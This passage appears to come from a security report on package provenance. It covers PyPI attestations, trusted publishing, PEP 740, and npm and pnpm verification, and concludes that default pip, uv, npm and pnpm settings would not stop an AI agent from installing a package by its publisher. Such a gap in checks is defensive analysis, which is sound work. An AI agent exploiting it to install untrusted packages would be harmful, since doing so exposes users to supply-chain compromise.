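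Much of the growth is automatic, because PyPI's official publishing workflow has produced attestations by default since version 1.11.0 (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024). More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. Since September 2026, npm has also let a package have several trusted publishers, so maintainers no longer need to keep a long-lived token for releases that one configuration could not cover (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

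PEP 740 deliberately makes no recommendation on whether pip should verify attestations. Python's newer lockfile format can record a package's expected publisher, but according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, neither pip nor uv checks it. The handbook page is undated, and later versions of either tool may behave differently.

npm verifies signatures and provenance through a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which users run after installing their packages (npm's *Viewing package provenance*). pnpm's rule remains optional in versions 10 to 12, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched it on. With default settings, then, none of these four installers would stop an agent from installing `<chart-helper>` because of who published it.
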